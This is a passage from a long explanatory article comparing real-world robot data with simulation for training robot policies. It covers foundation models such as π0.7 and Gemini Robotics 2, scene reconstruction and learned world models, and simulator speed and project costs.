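- first-person video of people doing tasks
- images, video and text from the web

The list doesn't include simulation. Ai and colleagues don't give a total number of hours. The company's first model, π0, was trained on 10,000 hours of demonstrations, according to Label Studio, which makes data-labelling software.

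Training adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[ log π(a | o, C) ]

Here a is the next stretch of recorded actions (50 steps, or one second on most of the robots), o is what the robot has recently sensed, and C is the context. In earlier models the context was little more than the instruction. In π0.7 it can also include the speed of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a note of any mistakes. These labels let the model learn what a clumsy attempt looks like, and an operator can later ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

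Ai and colleagues tested whether this helps. They sorted their recordings of people folding laundry by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. With the extra labels, performance kept rising as they added worse recordings. Without the labels, more data could make the model worse. They also found that removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth. These experiments are useful for deciding which real data to collect, but they don't compare real data with simulated data, so we can't conclude from them that simulation would have done worse.

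The model also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators who knew the original robot well but had never folded shirts with these arms. In this case, recordings from a small, light robot were an effective surrogate for recordings from a big, heavy one. In general, though, Ai and colleagues put success at 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar ones.

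With this much data, it is hard to say whether a task is unfamiliar. π0.7 could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps, although nobody had recorded that task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that, after a long search, the company found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material in a public dataset.

π0.7 includes an image generator that draws what the scene should look like when the current step is complete, and the policy can aim for that picture. This goes against Brooks's distrust of internal models, which has not prevailed even in a company that shares his preference for real robots.

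Google DeepMind has disclosed less about Gemini Robotics 2, which it released on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that controls a whole humanoid, "from feet to fingertips", but doesn't describe the training data. The model card for the version that runs on the robot, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists the types of training data (images, text, and robot sensor and action data) but not the amounts. The company tested that version in simulation and on real robots.

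Both companies start with models trained on text and images. π0.7 begins as Google's Gemma 3, and the reasoning model in the Gemini Robotics 2 family builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026). Much of these systems' ability to follow an instruction like "put the cup on the shelf" comes from that training, and they learn how to move from the robot recordings.

The "robot data" listed in a paper or model card can include simulated data. *UniWAM* (October 2026), which describes a research model, lists about 4,958 hours of robot data and 5,072 hours of human hands at work, but about 1,600 of the robot hours come from InternData-A1, a dataset that its makers generated largely in simulation. That leaves roughly 3,400 hours from physical robots, about a third of the total.

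Other companies are using data from people instead of robots. Dyna Robotics (2026) pre-trained its model DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person human video, a hundred times the reported figure for π0. This is real-world data, but in Levine's terms it is a surrogate, because a human hand differs from a robot gripper. One of his readers replied that a human hand may be a closer match than a gripper for a humanoid with dexterous hands.

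### How much is enough, and what breaks

Yao Maoqing, a partner at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told a Shanghai forum in July 2026 that reaching his goal for robots may take about 100 million hours of data, as reported by 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*. His goal is a robot that works out of the box, understands open-ended instructions and does everyday tasks, with a basic success rate of 70–80% on common ones. An operator who records 2,000 hours a year would need 50,000 years to produce that much data. With 10,000 operators and robots, it would take five years, even if every hour were usable. The estimate is a guess by someone who also runs a robot-data company, but if it is roughly right, teleoperation alone won't be enough, even as robots get cheaper.

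Adapting an existing model takes far less data. Parada says the on-device Gemini model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. In Google DeepMind's own tests, success rates rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one new robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another as the hours of data per task increased. Physical Intelligence now lets customers upload their own recordings and adapt its latest models to their robots, a service it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

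Levine expects most of the data to come from robots at work. Once a robot is useful enough for people to want it, it collects experience as it works, and the people around it can correct it. While working on the earlier model π0.5, his team found that telling a robot what to do next, such as "put the cup in the sink", gave it information it could learn from. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a 2026 talk, Levine says that most systems still learn mainly from demonstrations, and he presents learning from a robot's own experience as the next step. His company has started on this with a method that it says improves precise tasks using a few hours of data.

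Robots that learn by trial and error also break things, a problem that both Levine and his critics have described. Levine told the podcast of the AI company Imbue that a robot running a plain reinforcement learning algorithm, if left to practise washing dishes in a home, would probably wave its arm around and break the window, then the dishes, and then itself. Yao makes the same point about cost, saying that a single failure can destroy parts or a whole machine.

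Levine proposes starting with demonstrations, so that the robot is already fairly competent when it begins to practise, and choosing tasks in which mistakes do little harm. He contrasts washing dishes, which most parents would let a child try alone, with driving, which nobody would let a five-year-old try. A robot that misfolds a shirt can see the result and fold it again.

This works for shirts, but it means that a robot gains experience mainly of mistakes that people are willing to let it make. A household robot will eventually have to deal with a pan of boiling oil or a toddler underfoot, and nobody will let it learn to do so by trial and error. Demonstrations can show it what to do when all goes well, but it would have to practice recovering from its own errors in a simulator or with harmless stand-ins.

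## The case for building simulators out of real-world data

Some researchers agree with Levine that recordings of the real world have to come first, but want the robot to do most of its practice in simulation. The recordings show what cups, cables and kitchens are like, and a simulator built from them lets a robot fail thousands of times without breaking anything. If this works, companies would need far fewer than Yao's 100 million hours of data, and robots could practise recovering from mistakes that nobody would let them make in a home.

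### The precedent of language models

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path that language models took. From 2019 to about 2023, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them to predict the next word in more web text. Then they began choosing the training data more carefully. Removing repeated passages, cookie notices and other junk cut one web collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, and companies paid educated people to write good examples. All of this was imitation learning, but since 2024 developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a maths or programming problem and gets a score for its answer. Vedder says most training computation now goes into environments that set and score tasks like these.

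He thinks imitation had two faults that more text couldn't fix. When a model lacks the answer, a confident guess scores better at next-word prediction than "I don't know", because the guess shares more words with the right answer. Imitation is also purely observational, so a model gets no practice in working out what causes what. Early chat models would make a mistake and then use their own statement as evidence for it. Scoring the final answer penalises both behaviours.

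Robots trained to imitate people have a similar problem with reliability. If a robot has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable slip each second, it will finish a one-minute task only 55% of the time. The usual remedy, DAgger, is to let the robot act, have a person supply the right action for the situations it gets into, and retrain it on those corrections. Vedder considers it untenable for people to do this for every new task until the robot is reliable.

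He therefore wants reinforcement learning to replace human correction, and has "a high degree of confidence" that the winning method will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". "Traditional" means the simulator runs on hand-written physics instead of a neural network.

That preference is reasonable partly because reinforcement learning has to restart attempts and grade the results repeatedly, and a physics engine's numerical record of the scene makes both easy. Training a policy entirely inside a powerful learned simulator is also often intractable because each prediction takes so much computation, according to Paxton (2026) in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambahkt, whose work he presents, use the large learned simulator only to generate attempts. A small model that needs little computation then estimates how to adjust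 the policy.

But the analogy could support either kind of simulator. According to a blog post by the software company Daft, NVIDIA's Jim Fan draws the same parallel with language models but puts a learned simulator at the centre. His model would first learn to predict the next state of the physical world instead of the next word, then learn robot actions, and finally improve through reinforcement learning. Yang (2026) also favours learned simulators in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*. She points out that language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning became superhuman in games, mathematics and coding, where each attempt takes few resources, but not in robotics or scientific experiments, where each attempt takes many.

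The analogy is weakest where an action changes the world. When a language model writes a word, the computer adds it to the text in exactly the same way during training and afterwards. When a robot closes its gripper, the result depends on friction, weight and the shape of the cup. A simulator only approximates these, and reinforcement learning will find whatever works on the simulated cup, even if it would fail on a real one. Vedder's plan therefore depends on how well somebody can copy a real scene in simulation.

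### Rebuilding a real scene

Real-to-sim-to-real starts with a particular place, such as a table with a cup on it. Stanford CS224R (2026), a robot learning course, includes the step from reality back to the simulator in its general recipe for training robots in simulation.

Somebody first photographs the table from many angles. A common way to recover its appearance is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. An algorithm adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the photographs. In simplified form, it looks for the set of blobs G that minimises

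Σₖ ‖ Iₖ − R(G, cₖ) ‖²

where Iₖ is the k-th photograph, cₖ is the position of the camera that took it, and R draws the blobs as seen from that position. The result looks right even from angles that nobody photographed. But blobs have no weight, and a gripper would pass straight through them, so an engineer or a program has to give the cup and the table solid surfaces and mark the cup as something that can move.

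The cup then needs a mass and a coefficient of friction, which photographs don't show. Engineers can estimate them by system identification, which means fitting a simulator's physical parameters to measurements of the real thing. They move the real cup, record its position xₜ at each moment t, and choose the parameters θ that minimise

Σₜ ‖ xₜ(real) − xₜ(simulated with θ) ‖²

The movements a robot makes determine which properties of an object it can measure. If the robot pushes the cup along the table and releases it at speed v, the cup slides a distance d = v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the cup is released at half a metre per second and stops after 4 centimetres, μ is about 0.32. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so the robot could push the cup a thousand times without learning how heavy it is. A simulator fitted to those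 pushes would reproduce every slide but still get the force needed to grip the cup wrong. To find the mass, the robot has to lift the cup and measure the load.

How accurate these numbers must be is an open question. *Discussion and Open Problems*, a survey chapter on the reality gap, says that in practice, reducing the robot's loss of performance matters more than making the simulator match reality. It asks how a robot can best learn from a simulator whose parameters are wrong.

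World Labs, co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, acquired the robot simulation company SceniX in July 2026. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), published a week later, describes a complete version of the procedure. The results are self-reported.

The company records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, then rebuilds them in simulation. To check the copy, it sends the same sequence of commands to the real robot and the simulated one and compares what the objects do. Running this check without a policy makes it stricter, because a policy that can see an object drifting would correct for it and might hide the mismatch. Once the copy is good enough, the company varies the lighting, clutter, camera position, physics and placement of objects, trains a policy on the variations, looks for situations where it fails, and generates more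 practice in them. It then runs the policy on the real robot.

World Labs says that policies made this way used "zero real-world training data". That describes only how the policies were trained. The simulator was built from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations, so real data still comes first, as this approach recommends.

The company reports that five of its tasks each ran for an hour without anyone stepping in. One robot used two arms to route a power cord around a refrigerator, another plugged and unplugged cables, and others moved test tubes or picked single markers and pencils out of a pile. These tasks are hard to simulate because cables bend and objects in a pile push against one another. The company also filmed a robot packing boxes under changed lighting.

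An hour is a short test, however, and World Labs gives no success rates for these tasks. A robot that completes one cycle every 30 seconds does 120 cycles in an hour. Even if all 120 succeed, its failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would be impressive for a research robot, but in a factory it would mean 24 failures in an eight-hour shift, which would be a nuisance.

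The cost of rebuilding scenes could also limit the method. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that building a simulation that captures the properties on which success depends takes a lot of labour. World Labs says its system removes much of this labour and that one rebuilt task can serve many robots and policies, but it doesn't say how many hours a new task takes. A company that wants one skill in a new kitchen may do better to hire a teleoperator if rebuilding the kitchen takes an engineer a week, but teleoperation will look expensive if rebuilding takes only an afternoon.

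World Labs' results only partly support Vedder. He wants a traditional simulator, but the company says that matching reality consistently requires more than a traditional simulator can do. Its system uses a generative model to help produce appearance, shapes and dynamics, and combines different techniques depending on the task.

Rebuilt scenes also stay close to what somebody recorded. *World Modeling for Physical AI*, which deals with self-driving cars, calls Gaussian splatting a real advance but says that it alters recorded worlds instead of generating new ones. NVIDIA, Wayve and Waymo have each unveiled simulators that generate new worlds. In these simulators, one program sets where the cars and pedestrians are and how they behave, and a neural network then renders what the car's sensors would pick up. The program keeps a record of the scene, so the simulator doesn't have to rely on the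 pictures alone.

### Learning the physics from recordings

A world model goes further and learns the dynamics too. Its training data are recordings of what a robot sensed and what it did next. A network called an encoder first compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers z, known as a latent. A second network, f, then learns to predict the next latent from the last few and the action a. In its simplest form, training minimises

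E ‖ f(zₜ₋ₖ, …, zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖²

which is the average squared difference between the prediction and what really came next. A decoder turns the predicted latent back into an image.

Nobody has to enter a mass or a coefficient of friction into a simulator learned from real-world data. With a traditional simulator, somebody often has to specify shapes, contact, friction and how things deform, according to Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation*. A trained network learns whatever regularities help it predict, so a towel need not take more programming than a brick. However, no one can look up a cup's friction in the network or correct it by changing a number.

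A model can learn a lot about appearance and motion from ordinary video, but developers still need recordings that pair images with actions to teach it what a robot's commands do. A web video of someone pouring tea, for example, shows how tea moves but doesn't include the motor commands that would make a robot pour it.

Models trained to minimize squared error make blurry predictions when the same situation can end in different ways. If a cup balanced on the edge of a table falls left half the time and right half the time, the prediction with the lowest average error is a blur halfway between the two, which matches neither outcome. Many video models avoid this by using diffusion. Developers train the network to remove noise from images, and it then produces each new frame by starting from noise and cleaning it up, usually in several passes. This gives one sharp outcome instead of an average,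 but the extra passes take time.

To simulate more than one step, the program feeds the prediction back in as though it were a real observation. Errors then build up. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. After T steps the total error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

Suppose a model runs at 24 frames per second and adds up to 0.1 millimetres of error to a cup's position in each frame. If L, the factor by which existing error is multiplied each frame, is 1, the error can reach 2.4 centimetres after ten seconds, or 240 frames. If L is 1.01, perhaps because the cup is on a slope where small differences grow, the error can reach about 10 centimetres. If L is 0.99, perhaps because the cup is settling into a hollow, the error stays below 1 centimetre. A gripper may miss a cup that is 2 centimetres out of place, which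 makes long simulated tasks much harder than short ones.

Errors accumulate in both hand-written and learned simulators. A physics engine may put a rigid cup in the wrong place but will preserve its shape, while a learned model may also deform the cup slightly. The learned model was trained on real frames, but it predicts new frames from its own flawed ones. These resemble its training data less and less, so its predictions tend to get worse. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model on its own predictions or on deliberately damaged frames.

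Another remedy is to keep each simulated attempt short. *SuperMimic* (2026) does this for humanoid movement. A policy acts in an ordinary physics simulator, a network learns a world model from the results, and the policy improves through short attempts inside the learned model before the cycle repeats. Unlike the physics simulator, the learned model is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the outcome instead of finding out by trial and error. The resulting policy ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

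### From Genie to the 3D World Simulator

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known learned simulators of broad, open scenes. They build the world as the user moves, whereas a 3D scan is complete before anyone enters it. Google's *Project Genie* says that Genie 3 "generates the path ahead in real time", and *Genie 3* reports that the model runs at 24 frames per second at a resolution of 720p.

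Without a stored map, a network can keep a scene consistent only by taking its earlier frames into account. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* describes a demonstration in which the trees to the left of an ancient gate are still in place after 20 and 40 seconds of camera movement.

Published figures disagree on how long a generated scene stays consistent. *Genie 3* reports consistency "for minutes". *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, which implies one minute for the older model. Google DeepMind says that Genie 4 currently supports around a minute of continuous interaction. With a limit of one or two minutes, a robot that takes three minutes to clear a table couldn't rehearse the whole job in one session.

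Google DeepMind also lists limits of Genie 4 that matter for robots. Objects and visual details drift more noticeably after several complicated changes to the scene. Simulating interactions among several independent agents is still a research problem. Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so its simulations can't yet stand in for a particular customer's kitchen.

The controls are another obstacle. Users steer Genie 4 with a keyboard, a mouse and text. In Google DeepMind's robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 received the steps as captions while it drew the scene. The company calls this "an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But a caption such as "the arm lifts the cup" already specifies the outcome, so the setup doesn't test whether a particular grip would hold. Another of the company's prompts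 asks for a robot arm that drips liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny electric sparks. Drawing the sparks on request is good for films, but a simulator for robots should show them only if the arm's actions would cause them.

The 3D World Simulator covers much less of the world and takes real robot commands. Wang, Chou and colleagues built it for two-armed robots that fold cloth, pack boxes and insert plugs, and describe it in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*. It runs at more than 50 frames per second on a single RTX 5090 graphics card.

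The model predicts a three-dimensional scene rather than flat images. Three fixed cameras and two on the robot's wrists produce a cloud of coloured points. Such clouds are hard to predict because the number of points changes over time and the points have no fixed order. The encoder therefore sorts them into voxels, small cubes at fixed positions, and compresses these into a latent. A second network predicts the next latent directly, without diffusion, and the decoder turns the result into Gaussian blobs.

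Because the prediction is three-dimensional, the program can show consistent views of the same moment from any angle, including a wrist camera's. It can also include touch signals at the right places in the scene. Wang, Chou and colleagues can swap the room or the robot's appearance without changing the predicted objects.

However, the simulator covers only a small workspace, which somebody has to mark out by hand. The model treats everything outside it as still or as following simple equations. The project's online demonstration lets visitors move the arms, with a warning that the cloth will look strange if they move them to positions the training data doesn't cover.

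Narrow models can also stay stable for longer. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues report ten minutes of stable and accurate video at 15 frames per second for tasks such as grasping a mug or routing a rope. That is 9,000 frames, compared with 1,440 for a minute of Genie 3. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a model has far fewer ways to go wrong when simulating a mug on a table than a city street.

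### A simulator made of memories

The data-processing inequality also applies to learned simulators, so they can't supply facts missing from their recordings. They still produce a prediction when those facts are missing, and the strange-looking cloth is a mild example of the result. The venture capital firm a16z is optimistic about learned simulators but concedes that some events, such as a presidential motorcade, will never appear in the training data.

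The usual reply is that a model can recombine elements of its training data. In a16z's example, a network trained on many hours of driving in rainy Seattle or London can produce a realistic video of rain in Las Vegas. For a robot, the most useful combinations are mistakes followed by recoveries. One recording might show a robot knocking a cup over, and another a robot picking up a cup that was already on its side. A policy could practise the whole sequence in a world model even though no robot ever performed it. *World-Gymnast* (2026) argues that demonstrations rarely include such recoveries, and proposes training a vision-language-action model further with reinforcement learning inside a world model.

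Recombination can improve a policy without adding any information about the world. Suppose people recorded a robot picking up cups, half the time by the handle and half by the rim. The handle grip holds in 95% of attempts and the rim grip in 60%. A policy that copies the recordings uses each grip half the time, so it succeeds in 77.5% of attempts. A world model can learn both rates from the same recordings, and a policy trained in it will learn to use the handle every time and succeed in 95% of attempts.

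This is compatible with the data-processing inequality. The recordings already contained the fact that handles work better, and imitation failed to use it.

The same example shows how practice in a world model can go wrong. If nobody ever gripped a cup by its base, the model still has to predict how that grip will turn out. If it wrongly predicts a 99% success rate, reinforcement learning will train the robot to grip cups by the base, and the real robot will drop them. The better the algorithm is at searching, the more likely it is to find an error like this.

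Some evidence suggests that policies can work despite such errors. Wang, Chou and colleagues trained policies only on data from the 3D World Simulator and filmed them on a real robot, handling a cloth, inserting a plug and pushing a T-shaped block. The films show that transfer to a real robot is possible, but not how often it works.

When a policy fails on the robot, developers can record the failure, add it to the training data and update the simulator. World Labs proposes a loop like this. A few dropped cups would be enough to teach a model not to grip a cup by its base, and would cost much less than teaching the whole skill on the robot, though these failures still have to happen on the real robot first.

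## How much time and money simulation saves

Both sides agree that practice in simulation takes less time and money than practice on robots. They disagree about how much the saving matters, which depends partly on its size. Training can run thousands of times faster in simulation, but a whole research project speeds up far less, because people spend many of its hours on other work.

### Experience per hour

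The amount of experience that a set-up produces in an hour is

E = N × s

where N is the number of copies running at once and s is the speed of each copy relative to real time. A hundred simulated robots at three times real time produce 300 hours of experience every hour. For a real robot, s is 1 while it practises and 0 while it waits for somebody to repair it or tidy the table.

The best-known example is the robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2018 to turn a block in its palm. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes 384 machines, each with 16 processor cores, that together generated about two years, or 17,500 hours, of simulated experience per hour. If each core ran one copy of the simulation, each copy ran at just under three times real time, and most of the speed came from the number of copies. The policy needed about 100 years of experience,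 which took 50 hours to generate. Collecting the same experience on hardware would take 17,500 hands working day and night for 50 hours, or one hand working for a century.

OpenAI paid Google only $3,500 for the computing, according to Nakashima (2018), who covered the project for the Associated Press. That is about 0.4 cents per hour of experience. It is also less than two weeks' pay for one researcher earning $100,000 a year, and the team had about two dozen researchers.

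The figure of 17,500 hands overstates the saving, though. The policy reached the same performance after about three years of experience when the simulator's physics were held fixed. It needed the other 97 years to learn to cope with varied physics, so that it would also work on the real hand. A policy trained on real hands wouldn't need that extra training. If it learned as quickly as the policy did in the fixed simulator, about 525 hands could train it in 50 hours. That is still more hands than any laboratory had in 2018, but 33 times fewer than 17,500.

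The century of experience was needed partly because the learning method was inefficient. *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022) describes a controller that took about 600 hours of processor time to train, compared with 300,000 for OpenAI's. The hands and tasks differed, but the paper attributes most of the reduction in training time to the choice of algorithm. A better algorithm also reduces the experience needed on a real robot, where each hour costs far more.

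Google had used real robots two years earlier (Levine, 2016, *Deep Learning for Robots*). *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) reports that between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months, reaching into bins of household and office objects. People only swapped the objects and turned the system on. The system checked each grasp automatically, first by testing whether the arm's fingers had closed completely, then by comparing pictures of the bin before and after the arm dropped whatever it held.

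Grasping kept improving with more data. A network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed on 47.5% of its test grasps, while one trained on all of them failed on 17.5%. Meanwhile, the grippers wore down differently, so the arms were no longer identical by the end.

Robots also spend much of their time idle. In Google Research's follow-up, *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, seven robots ran for a combined 800 hours over four months, or less than an hour a day each. E was therefore about 0.27, which means the seven robots together produced less experience than one robot running without a break.

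### What one graphics card can do now

Running more copies of a simulation on a graphics processor can greatly shorten training. *Isaac Gym* (2021) reports that training a simulated hand to turn a cube took about 14 hours with 256 copies and about one hour with 16,384. A later project, DeXtreme, collected 42 years of simulated experience in 32 hours on a single server, according to NVIDIA. That is about 11,500 hours of experience per hour of real time, two-thirds of the rate OpenAI got from 384 machines.

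*Isaac Lab* reports speeds for 2025 that include the time spent on learning. With eight graphics processors, the simulation ran at more than 900,000 steps per second on a task in which a robot hand grasps and lifts an object, and at more than 1.6 million on one in which an arm opens a drawer. The speedup over real time depends on how much simulated time each step covers. At 900,000 steps per second, the simulation runs at 15,000 times real time if a step covers a sixtieth of a second, but only 900 times if it covers a thousandth.

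*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of seven simulators, avoids this problem by using the same time step, a hundredth of a second, for all of them. The tests ran on an RTX 5070, a graphics card for home computers. In one scene a robot arm moved at random, and in the other a stack of 27 cubes fell to the ground. The tests measured only the physics, without cameras or learning. Each simulator ran as many copies as it could handle, and the table converts the results into multiples of real time.

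| Simulator | Robot arm | 27 falling cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 111,000 | 223 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 35,400 | 1,660 |
| MJX | 19,100 | 53 |
| Isaac Lab | 18,500 | 4,720 |
| ManiSkill | 1,490 | 738 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 1,350 | 0.3 |
| Madrona | not supported | 4,810 |

The arm in this test doesn't have to pick anything up. Genesis simulates the arm fastest, but it is about 500 times slower when it simulates dropped cubes, while Isaac Lab is only four times slower. MuJoCo Playground simulates the cubes slower than real time, so dropping real cubes would be a faster way to collect experience.

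Contacts account for much of the difference. MuJoCo Playground is a set of ready-made robot tasks that runs on MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) explain in *MuJoCo Playground* that MJX has to fix the size of its calculations in advance, so its computing time grows with the number of possible contacts, whether or not they happen. Twenty-seven cubes can form 351 pairs and each cube can also hit the ground, while a cluttered kitchen shelf would have even more possible contacts.

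Newer engines reduce this problem, but the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, published in 2026, reports that MuJoCo Warp, one of the solvers in Newton, is 252 times as fast as MJX for walking and 475 times as fast for manipulation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used a smaller card and different scenes, it was about twice as fast for the arm and 31 times as fast for the cubes. An earlier NVIDIA announcement, *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation*, reports a gain of no more than 65% over PhysX, the older engine in Isaac Lab, for manipulating objects in the hand. A laboratory that already uses Isaac Lab can expect a gain closer to 65% than to the multiples reported against MJX.

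Running many copies of a simulation at once increases total output less for soft materials and liquids than for rigid robots. Gupta and Rohilla (2026), in *Alloy*, measured this in their own engine, which simulates rigid robots, cloth, cables and liquids in one scene. Going from one copy to 64 multiplied total output by 39 for a robot arm, 20 for a cotton sheet and 13 for a glassful of water being poured. A single pour already contains many particles, which probably leaves less of the processor idle for other copies to use.

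Cameras also slow simulation down. On one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, Isaac Lab's most realistic camera ran out of memory with more than 48 copies, though its simpler cameras allowed several thousand. Gupta and Rohilla rendered about 70,800 depth images per second at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 4,100 at 256 by 256. For a policy that uses 15 images per simulated second, those rates allow about 4,700 and 275 times real time, not counting time for physics or learning. A 64 by 64 image is enough to find a block on a bare table, but probably not to read the label on a jar.

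Zakka and colleagues' simulated arm, which picks up a small block, ran at about 37,000 steps per second with physics and cameras both included. If a grasp attempt lasts ten seconds and the policy acts 15 times a second, Google's 800,000 attempts would come to 120 million steps, which the simulator could run in 54 minutes instead of two months. However, the simulated arm moved in a single plane and handled only one kind of block, while Google's arms picked from bins of staplers, sponges and tape dispensers. A simulator would need models of all those objects to produce comparable experience.

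In the block-picking task, physics, rendering and running the policy took 43% of the training time, and updating the network took most of the rest. Even if those first three steps took no time, training would be only about 1.75 times as fast.

### From a training run to a research project

Zakka and colleagues trained policies for six robots and got them working on the hardware in less than eight weeks. The training times they list add up to little more than two hours: 5 minutes for a four-legged robot on flat ground, up to 15 or 30 for each of three humanoids, 30 for a hand that turns a cube, and 10 for each of two arm tasks. The team certainly trained more than once, and the four-legged robot needed further training for rough ground, but most of the eight weeks must have gone to something other than the final training runs.

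Training time matters because a researcher may have to revise a robot's reward and retrain it many times. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping its gripper near a cup may learn to hover beside the cup forever. The researcher then changes the reward, trains again and finds another problem. Suppose this takes ten rounds, with two hours of thought in each. The work takes 120 hours if each training run takes ten hours, and about 22 hours if each run takes ten minutes. Training 60 times faster makes the whole project only about five and a half times faster, because the researcher still needs the same time to think.

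The same arithmetic applies to a whole project, such as teaching one robot arm to shelve cups by trial and error. The hours below are invented, except the 800 hours of training, which match Google's follow-up experiment. The researcher compares ten policies over 100 trials each, and each trial takes two minutes, including putting the cup back.

| Stage | Hours with the robot only | Hours with simulation |
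|---|---|---|
| Design | 40 | 40 |
| Building the test rig or simulated environment | 40 | 120 |
| Training | 800 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 33 | 4 |
| Repair | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 953 | 182 |

Simulation makes training 100 times faster and the project about five times faster. Building the environment takes longer, because somebody has to model the cups, match the simulated arm to the real one and write the rewards. The four hours of evaluation cover the simulated tests and 100 trials of the best policy on the robot. A faster simulator would help this laboratory little, since even instant training would save only eight of the 182 hours.

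The case for simulated training is strongest when a robot has to learn almost from nothing, and weaker when the laboratory starts from a model already trained to control robots. Google DeepMind's on-device robot model can adapt to a new robot with a few hours of demonstrations. If five hours of demonstrations were enough for the cups, the project would take 158 hours without simulation, slightly less than with it.

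Evaluation would still take 33 hours of robot time in that project, with only 100 trials per policy. A policy that succeeds in 80 of 100 trials could have a true success rate from about 71% to 87%. A researcher needs about 900 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time. For ten policies, that is 9,000 trials, or 300 hours on the robot. In simulation, 9,000 trials can run in parallel in minutes, which saves a lot of time if the results hold for the robot.

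Researchers usually run few trials on real robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran 100 trials of each policy in simulation and ten on a real robot hand. In the ten real trials of one policy, the number of successful turns before a failure ranged from 1 to 50. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on methods for multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 report how many trials their success rates are based on.

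### What a simulator costs to use

The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* says that simulated data has a negligible marginal cost, which is true once the objects, tasks and software exist. A laboratory that studies walking can often use a published model of its robot and needs little else, but one that studies how robots tidy kitchens has to build or buy hundreds of simulated objects.

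Designing rewards also takes skilled labour, and robotics researchers seem to be moving away from it. In Abuelsamen's survey, methods that train in simulation outnumbered those that learn from human demonstrations by 13 to 4 in 2023. By 2025, 22 of 34 methods learned from demonstrations. Simulators became much faster over the same period, so speed can't have been the deciding factor. Abuelsamen describes the switch as trading the problem of designing rewards for that of collecting data.

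Coding agents may now bring the labour cost down. Gupta and Rohilla started eight sessions of Claude Opus 5.5, each on a fresh machine with one modest graphics card, and let the agent read only the documentation that comes with their engine. The agents installed it, wrote the training code and produced working policies in simulation:

- a four-legged robot that followed walking commands in 95% of test runs after 4 minutes of training
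- a robot that lifted a cable off a table in 94.5% after about 15 minutes
- a robot that poured at least three-quarters of the water into a bowl in 92% after about 39 minutes

One agent also wrote its own cup-pouring task. Its second attempt at a reward led to a policy that passed all 256 tests after about 70 minutes of training. If renting the card costs a dollar an hour, that run cost about $1.17.

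Gupta and Rohilla work for the company that makes the engine, each result comes from a single training run, and nobody tried these policies on a robot. Matching a simulator to a particular robot also takes measurements that a coding agent can't make by itself. Still, the agents did the kind of work that takes the most hours in the simulated project above. If they cut the building time from 120 hours to 20, the total would fall from 182 hours to 82, which would save far more time than any faster physics engine could.

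### What robots cost

Robots have become much cheaper. Levine told Patel that he worked with a $400,000 robot called the PR2 in 2014, and that he bought arms for $30,000 each when he started his laboratory at Berkeley. By 2025, Physical Intelligence was paying about $3,000 per arm, and he said the company thought arms could be made for a small fraction of that. The comparison is uneven, because the PR2 had two arms and could drive around. Levine attributes the fall partly to larger production runs and partly to visual feedback, which lets a robot correct its own errors without the precise, expensive joints of a factory robot.

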